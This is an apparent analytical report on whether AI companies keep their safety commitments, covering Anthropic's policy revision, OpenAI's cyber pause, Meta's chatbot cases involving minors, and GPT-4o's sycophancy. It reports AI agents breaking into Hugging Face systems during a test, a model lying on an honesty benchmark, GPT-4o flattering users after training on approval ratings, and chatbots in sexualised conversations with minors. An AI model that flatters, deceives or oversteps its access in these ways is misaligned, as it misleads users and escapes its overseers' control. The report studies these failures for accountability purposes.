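Karnofsky argues that the promise also relied on a clear warning sign that never appeared. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either. If Anthropic alone stopped during that time, governments might decide that it was raising a false alarm, and less careful companies would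 take the lead.

The requirements for the next levels were also out of reach. People at Anthropic generally took them to include protecting models from theft by the most capable states. A report by the research organisation RAND had found the highest security standard "currently not possible", yet Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet the standard in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

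Karnofsky's most troubling argument is that the promise distorted the safety assessments. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to stop while its competitors continued. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on course. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make an unreasonable judgement, but he expected it to be easier to report risks honestly once doing so no longer meant having to stop.

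He also gives an example of a goal that worked. The old policy led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Teams across the company had to cooperate despite having other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much without the policy. He thinks the goal succeeded because it was ambitious but achievable, and because the risk of public embarrassment was enough to make people work for it. The new policy therefore includes a public list of such goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

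Karnofsky wanted the change sooner, because abandoning the promise at the last moment would have taught other companies that safety commitments disappear once they become inconvenient. He accepts that regulators may now conclude they can't leave safety to companies, and thinks they would be right.

### What critics answer

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher points out that two researchers predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

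The change closely fits the definition of a revision, since Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Karnofsky's reasons may still be sincere. If the strictest rules were impossible to meet, keeping them would have led to either a breach or a dishonest test result. But his argument about pressure on assessors also supports keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders would face the same uncertainty, but they would have less to lose by admitting it.

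Gallagher also describes a gap in the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic met this duty with a separate, much less detailed document that left more to its discretion, so its fuller voluntary policy was not legally binding. The law also lets a developer revise its framework without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

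Anthropic's list of versions shows four more between April and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic keeps old versions and marked-up comparisons online, which at least makes these changes easy to find.

### Disputes over rules still in force

A company can sometimes avoid a rule without rewriting it. Gallagher gives an example from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Few safety rules are this specific, and without a numerical limit the dispute might never have become public.

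In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards in case the model acted against its users' intentions. OpenAI called its framework ambiguous and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also act independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the wording clear. It is hard to say beyond doubt that OpenAI broke its promise, but it is fair to hold any ambiguity against OpenAI because it wrote the rule.

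### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its weaker safety policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wanted the company to give up a different promise. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Hegseth demanded access for all lawful purposes and set a deadline of 27 February.

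Amodei refused, arguing that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

After the refusal, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. Sam Altman said it included similar limits. He later admitted that the timing had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI renegotiated some of the wording.

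Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two procurement laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the two designations. She found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the government's control over how it obtains AI during a military conflict. Together, the rulings let Anthropic continue to work with civilian agencies but not on Pentagon contracts.

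Anthropic told the courts that the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart the weekend after the refusal. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion, so the company could evidently afford its decision. It could not have known that in February, when it accepted the risk knowing that a competitor was available to take its place.

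This is the clearest case of a promise kept under pressure, and the two exclusions resemble those Google had deleted a year earlier. They were also easy to keep in one respect, because Anthropic only had to refuse to change a contract, whereas a promise to pause requires a company to stop work it badly wants to do.

### OpenAI's pause and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their cyber abilities. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the intrusion and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

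Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting further development of a model with Critical abilities until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. The evidence was preliminary and the halt was partial, so the pause is better described as a precaution prompted by the framework than as proof that OpenAI would obey its strictest rule.

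The pause had drawbacks for OpenAI, which estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Liu reports that investors were already disappointed by OpenAI's growth compared with Anthropic's, and that OpenAI's operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion in the second quarter. Altman still expected to release a new model soon, and said the pause would affect later ones. Some commentators suspected that a safety pause could disguise a training run that was going badly. Outsiders could not rule this out, because they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the danger and the repairs.

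Anthropic followed on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe a policy like Anthropic's would make any leading company slow development significantly on its own. The two pauses suggest that companies are more able to hold back alone than he allowed. They don't clearly refute him, though, because OpenAI's was partial and Anthropic's covers only general release, so the company can still train models and use them internally.

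The intrusion also led to lawsuits, including one that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The state regards the attack as a foreseeable result of inadequate protection, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI has called the intrusion a "warning shot". In August it tightened its research environments and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools, which suggests some of what had been lacking. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

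These repairs don't prove the state's case, and California's rules of evidence generally prevent plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove negligence. What OpenAI knew before the intrusion will matter more. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times investigation which found that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months earlier. Company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. If that is accurate, it is much stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the intrusion itself, which might also have happened to a careful company.

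A separate class action, also described by Duball, accuses OpenAI of breaking California's law against computer intrusion and argues that the company can't avoid liability by saying its agents acted on their own. Neither suit requires proof that OpenAI broke its own framework, and a court could find that OpenAI followed the framework and was still negligent.

### The promises of autumn 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for slower AI development, and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis, who also head leading AI companies, endorsed it within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

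The White House then agreed to the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The agreement calls for internal controls to monitor what models can do and to stop them from breaking into other systems. Duball reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", though the White House announced no means of enforcement.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

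In a more practical change, outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), confirms that they have started work at Anthropic. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published in October, says six METR staff have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

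Anthropic has also set itself goals with deadlines. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, in October 2026, nearly three months early. The system had to find more of these than paid outsiders did, a test that Anthropic designed and judged itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports another goal, a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

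| Promise | What would show that companies kept it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment: safety teams and evaluation partnerships by 31 December 2026, review committees by 31 January 2027 | Named teams, partners and committee members | Anyone, if companies name them; evaluators and committees for whether the controls work |
| Paris Call: outside testing "where appropriate" | A test in every appropriate case | Nobody, until the signatories define "appropriate" |
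| Paris Call: shared alerts about serious incidents | A prompt alert after an incident | The signatories who should receive it |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, every three to six months | A dated report | Anyone for the date; outside reviewers for redacted parts |
| Anthropic's framework on pace, by 15 January 2027 | The published document | Anyone |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Critical findings that reach the public | The evaluators, and readers of what they publish |

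The evaluators are best placed to detect paper compliance, because they can see whether a safety test changed a decision. They could also have helped with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which outsiders had only OpenAI's published account to rely on. But they can't stop a release, and they depend on the company for access. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change what it does. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, who warns that outside evaluation can become "a checkbox exercise" unless someone can make companies fix what the evaluators find.

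## Court files and leaks: Meta's chatbots and minors

Until outside evaluators began working inside AI companies, the public learned how those companies made decisions mainly from leaks and lawsuits. One of the most detailed records covers decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, about romantic and sexual conversations between its chatbots and people under 18.

### What Meta had promised

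Meta has had responsible AI principles since 2021, when it listed five "pillars": privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. It also joined the White House commitments in July 2023.

Some of Meta's promises about young users were more specific. In January 2024 it announced that it would start hiding posts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers' accounts on Facebook and Instagram (Fortune, 2024).

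Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, had already asked Meta in September 2023 to keep minors away from chatbots, accusing it of "rushing out a product prematurely". In a second letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Markey (2025) complained that the company had disregarded this request and ignored a question about whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on young people. Meta did confirm that it used teenagers' conversations to train its AI.

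### Messages from early 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of failing to protect children from sexual exploitation on its platforms. In January 2026 the state filed some of the internal messages it had obtained through discovery, the process in American lawsuits that lets each side make the other hand over relevant documents. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages, which date from the first months of 2024, shortly after Meta broke up its Responsible AI team.

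In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic AI characters who were under 18. Sinha didn't think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters because "it sexualizes minors".

Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with them on this point. In February an employee, whose name is redacted in the filing, wrote that Zuckerberg believed adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance and wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex, and to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship".

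Safety staff appear to have lost the argument over parental controls. In March one employee told another that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but managers in the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two employees also discussed work on romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise. He worried that teenagers could come to use them mainly for sexual interactions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

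The state says the messages show that Zuckerberg rejected his safety staff's recommendations, but he didn't write any of the messages cited in the filing. The claim about parental controls comes from an employee repeating what managers had said about a decision by Zuckerberg, and managers sometimes invoke the chief executive to end an argument. The exchange is better evidence that safety staff asked for parental controls and didn't get them than that Zuckerberg himself refused.

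Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even the chosen documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. This is a fair reading of the February message, but Meta's products weren't following any such order 14 months later. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, as well as sexual role-play open to users of all ages.

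Some theories of why principles give way fit the messages better than others. Sinha, Davis and Clegg all raised the ethical problem in plain terms while the company was still deciding, so ethical fading doesn't explain their part in the decision. The exchange about parental controls looks more like Frimpong's "reduced escalation capacity", in which ethics staff can advise but can't stop a launch. The evidence of commercial pressure is weaker. Torrez says Meta chose profit over child safety, and a companion that parents can't turn off would probably get more use. But nobody mentions revenue, a rival or a launch date in the messages Reuters quotes.

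### The chatbot rules

In August 2025 Horwitz, a Reuters journalist, reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, which was more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

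One passage in the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another allowed it to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that the child's body was a masterpiece, though the rules forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules also permitted a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up a story about a living person's health if it added a disclaimer.

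Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the passages about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, and Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

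The rules stated that they didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, but they were too detailed to look like a mistake. For example, if a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, the chatbot could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Someone had thought about where to draw lines, and several departments had approved the rules.

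If the passages expressed what Meta wanted, its public account of its policies was false. Meta's explanation that they were an error answers the charge of bad intent, but it would mean that lawyers, policy staff and an ethicist had approved a text that contradicted company policy on the sexualisation of children. That would be paper compliance, because the review took place but missed the kind of problem it existed to catch.

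Earlier drafts could help settle which account is right. Hawley (2025), a Republican senator, opened an investigation the day after Horwitz's report and demanded every draft and final version of the standards, and records of who had decided to change them, when and why. Markey asked how Meta had produced and approved the standards and whether the people who red-teamed its chatbots used them. A draft in which a lawyer had questioned the passage and a manager had restored it would be strong evidence of intent. If no reviewer had commented on the passage in any draft, Meta's explanation would be more plausible.

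Meta's rules show only what it permitted, so tests of the chatbots' behaviour matter too. Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates media for families, tested Meta AI that month. It found that the chatbots took part in discussions of self-harm and other dangerous activities, ignored requests for support and presented themselves as real people, and it recommended that nobody under 18 use them. The organisation campaigns for stricter protection of children, but its tests didn't depend on documents that one side in a lawsuit had selected.

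In October 2025 Meta announced it would build new parental controls for its AI characters. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it withdrew the characters from teenagers until the new version was ready. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes Meta describing this as "delivering on our promise of parental controls". If the employee's account from March 2024 is accurate, the company took 19 months to promise what its safety staff had asked for. By then it had faced two critical news investigations, letters from senators and an approaching trial.

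### Test results shown to the jury

In February 2026, New York University professor Damon McCoy testified as an expert witness before the jury in New Mexico. He presented results from a June 2025 report on Meta's own red-teaming of a chatbot product. A test counted as a failure if the chatbot's answer broke Meta's content policies.

| Subject of the test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
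| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Meta objected that it had never released the product, and said the test results were the reason. Axios' headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), makes clear that the product was unreleased, but NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* says the tests showed that "its AI chatbots" broke the rules up to 67% of the time. A reader would reasonably assume that children were using these chatbots.

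If Meta's account is right, these results show that the safety review worked. The testers found serious faults, and the company didn't launch the product. This would be a notable exception, since practitioners often say that their reviews change nothing. But it wouldn't show that the chatbots already available to teenagers were any safer.

The percentages also don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because red-teamers try to provoke bad answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that one conversation in 10,000 includes a request like those in the first category, and that the chatbot fails two-thirds of the time. It would then give about 67 bad answers per million conversations. A service with a billion conversations a month would produce about 67,000 bad answers, even at that small rate.

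### What the courts decided

The New Mexico case began before the disputed messages, and most of it has nothing to do with AI. In 2023 state investigators set up a profile of a fictional 13-year-old, and adults soon sent it many sexual images and solicitations (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico*). In the first phase of the trial, a jury heard the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, and in the second, a judge decided whether Meta had created a public nuisance (New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, 2026).

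In March 2026 the New Mexico jury found that Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. PPC Land reports that the jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. Meta's lawyers had argued that the company was open about the dangers. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," the defence said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*.

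The jurors heard McCoy's evidence about chatbots, but the verdict doesn't show how much it mattered to them or establish who approved romantic chatbots. It does show that statements about safety can have legal force even in voluntary policies or publicity, so a company can reduce this kind of legal risk by promising less as well as by making its products safer.

On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category traditionally applied to dangers such as polluted waterways. Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, report that the $567 million will go to a fund for teenagers' mental health and that the judge's other orders will last five years. Most of those orders concern social media, but Meta must also prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its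 chatbots, and prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss sexual interactions with a child.

This part of the case is the most relevant to the chatbot rules, because the judge has turned a ban that Meta said was already in its policies into a legal duty. The effect is limited for now. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) notes that the orders cover only one state and set no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal.

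The judge refused to restrict infinite scrolling, automatic video playback and Meta's recommendation algorithms. He thought such limits might violate free-speech protections and section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He also reasoned that restricting Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage, because its competitors use the same features. Section 230 may apply differently to chatbots. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Horwitz that a company that produces troubling content itself is in a different position from one that lets a user post it, though she said the law was unsettled.

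On 26 August Meta agreed to settle a separate case brought by a large group of states over addictive social media, misleading statements about its risks and the collection of children's data. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists the terms, which include daily time limits, a block on night-time use and an independent auditor. It doesn't mention chatbots, and New Mexico isn't among the states it names. A federal judge has approved the agreement, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026).

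| Outcome in 2026 | Who decided | Money | What it covers | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March verdict | Jury | $375 million | Misleading statements about the safety of Facebook and Instagram | Part of the evidence, with no separate finding |
| August nuisance ruling | Judge | $567 million | Harm to children from the platforms | Limits on romantic and sexual conversations |
| August settlement | Meta and the states, with a judge's approval | Up to about $17 billion over ten years | Addictive design, misleading statements, children's data | Not among the listed terms |

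The settlement has little to do with AI, but some of its terms depend on what Meta's competitors do. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta will pay about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount. The default time limit for teenagers is two hours a day, and falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. Meta is acting like a player in the two-company game that will take more care if its rivals do. Calvert notes a less charitable view, that the agreement is "regulatory capture via litigation" because it puts pressure on competitors that had no part in the case.

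Spread evenly over ten years, the $17 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The required changes to its products may cost Meta more than the payments.

State officials have started to turn their attention to AI. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day the settlement was announced that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*). Torrez is working with New Mexico legislators on bills that would cover both chatbots and social media, according to Fortune (2026).

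### What litigation files show, and how they mislead

Internal documents can show what particular people knew on a particular date, which scorecards and anonymous interviews usually can't. Meta can't plausibly say that nobody foresaw the danger of sexualised chatbots, because its heads of child safety policy, global safety and global policy all wrote about it. People interviewed later may also remember themselves as more principled than they were, whereas Sinha wrote the objection in January 2024, before anyone knew it would look wise.

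Court files sometimes show that a company had estimated a drawback of its decision. Documents shown at the New Mexico trial included an estimate by Meta employees of the effect of encrypting Facebook Messenger by default, as Zuckerberg had decided to do in 2019. According to Gioino, they calculated that it would affect the company's ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. The estimate doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because encryption also protects the privacy of everyone who uses the service, including children.

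Court files are a much less reliable guide to how often something happens, because lawyers choose which documents to present. Suppose staff at two companies object to features of new products.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections from safety staff | 500 | 50 |
| Objections that managers accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Objections that managers overruled | 450 | 10 |

The New Mexico filing shows that Meta's safety staff lost an important argument about chatbots, but it can't show how often they lose. If managers accepted 10% of safety objections at one company and 80% at another, a lawyer suing either company could still file ten messages in which managers overruled safety staff, and the two sets might look equally damning.

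Meta can correct a misleading selection by producing the documents that the state left out, and its failure to do so can count against it. But Meta also has reasons to withhold documents, which may reveal business plans or help people who are suing it elsewhere. The public therefore sees a selection made by two parties, neither of which is trying to give a balanced picture. The February message is unusually useful because it helps Meta even though it appeared in the state's own filing.

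People who describe a case afterwards may have interests too. In NYU's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), McCoy's own research centre credits itself with providing "critical research-based evidence" and refers to "guilty verdicts" in New Mexico and Los Angeles. Both were civil cases, in which a jury can find a defendant liable but can't convict anyone of a crime.

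Lawsuits also produce evidence only about companies that are sued, and a settlement can stop more from coming out. Zuckerberg was expected to testify at the states' trial in California, which ended in its second week when Meta settled. Apart from a few companies such as OpenAI, which faces lawsuits of its own, Meta's competitors have not had to disclose comparable messages about their chatbots. The larger amount of evidence about Meta therefore doesn't show that safety staff at its competitors win more arguments.

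## A company's own review and usage data: OpenAI's GPT-4o

Meta's internal messages became public because a state sued the company, whereas OpenAI chose to publish an account of one of its own failures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the update made the chatbot flatter its users. OpenAI published its account within a week of withdrawing the update. The company had already faced complaints about how it tested GPT-4o before launch, and the model is now the subject of a growing number of lawsuits.

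### One week of testing

OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test new models before releasing them. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report of July 2024, republished by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One of three people familiar with the matter said "We basically failed at the process," and all three said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry.

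A spokesperson replied that the launch had been stressful but that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. An anonymous member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that this was "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

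If that account is right, the tests were more than a formality, because a bad result would have changed which model OpenAI released, though not the release date. Neither the promise nor the framework set a minimum length for testing, so a one-week test didn't breach them. But the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that the group would have little time to do so, which left less opportunity for anyone to object.

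More testing time would probably not have prevented the later trouble with GPT-4o. The framework dealt with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so even two months of testing might not have covered flattery, or how the chatbot responds to someone who confides in it for months.

### How user ratings reward flattery

To turn a base model into one for ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains it on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether the answer is correct, is safe, and follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave.

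OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and they rate an answer before they can find out whether it was good advice. Someone who asks about leaving a job to sell an invention may well prefer "This is brilliant" to a list of reasons why the invention might not sell.

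Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that answers look better without being better. Training makes whatever earns approval more common, so this can happen without the model having any wish to please.

An invented example shows how several small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose that OpenAI scores two possible answers as follows.

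| | Main reward signals | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signals have the rest, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher when *w* is above 0.4. Suppose *w* starts at 0 and engineers have three improvements to the model that each raise *w* by 0.15 as a side effect. When they test each improvement separately, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.645. When they combine all three, *w* is 0.45 and the flattering answer wins by 0.735 to 0.71.

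OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but it describes a similar pattern. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI put the update through several checks. The offline tests, in which a model answers prepared questions before release, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. This was non-implementation, since OpenAI had a written principle but no release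 test for it.

OpenAI next ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If approval ratings had pushed the model towards flattery in training, a test that also relied on approval was likely to make the flattery look like an improvement.

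OpenAI also has expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some said that the updated GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the trial results were favourable. It now describes this decision as "the wrong call".

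The testers had no veto, which is another case of the reduced escalation capacity Frimpong describes. Still, the decision to overrule them can be explained without assuming bad motives. Managers in many industries would trust a trial with real customers over a few colleagues' unease, and OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account of the decision.

### The withdrawal and the new release rules

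OpenAI released the update to users on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of the two reviews, so the update reached a great many people in a few days.

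In its first review, OpenAI said little about the cause except that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, criticised that review as "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure.

In the second review, OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain the new version's known limitations.

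Anyone can check the last promise by reading OpenAI's release notes. The first is more important but much harder to check, because the public may never learn of a launch that OpenAI blocks on its testers' advice. There is some evidence that OpenAI has followed through on testing. At the time of the update, it had researchers studying users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT but did not use their work in release decisions. In October 2025, it published results from new tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, which it was adding to its standard set for future models.

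### What the reviews left out

OpenAI's own review revealed that expert testers had doubts and that OpenAI gave more weight to a user trial. No scorecard or outside test could have shown this. A company's own review can be better evidence of how a release decision went wrong than almost anything an outsider can collect. But OpenAI also chose what to leave out, including the trial's figures, who made the decision, and how much it mattered whether users came back more often.

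A New York Times investigation in November 2025 filled some of these gaps. According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model and lost the argument. The Times describes the model as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy is hard to defend if the team described the model the same way, but it is compatible with the Times's account if the description is only the newspaper's.

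The investigation also found signs of trouble before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the article, reports that one of the first came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o is therefore unlikely to have ended this effect on some users.

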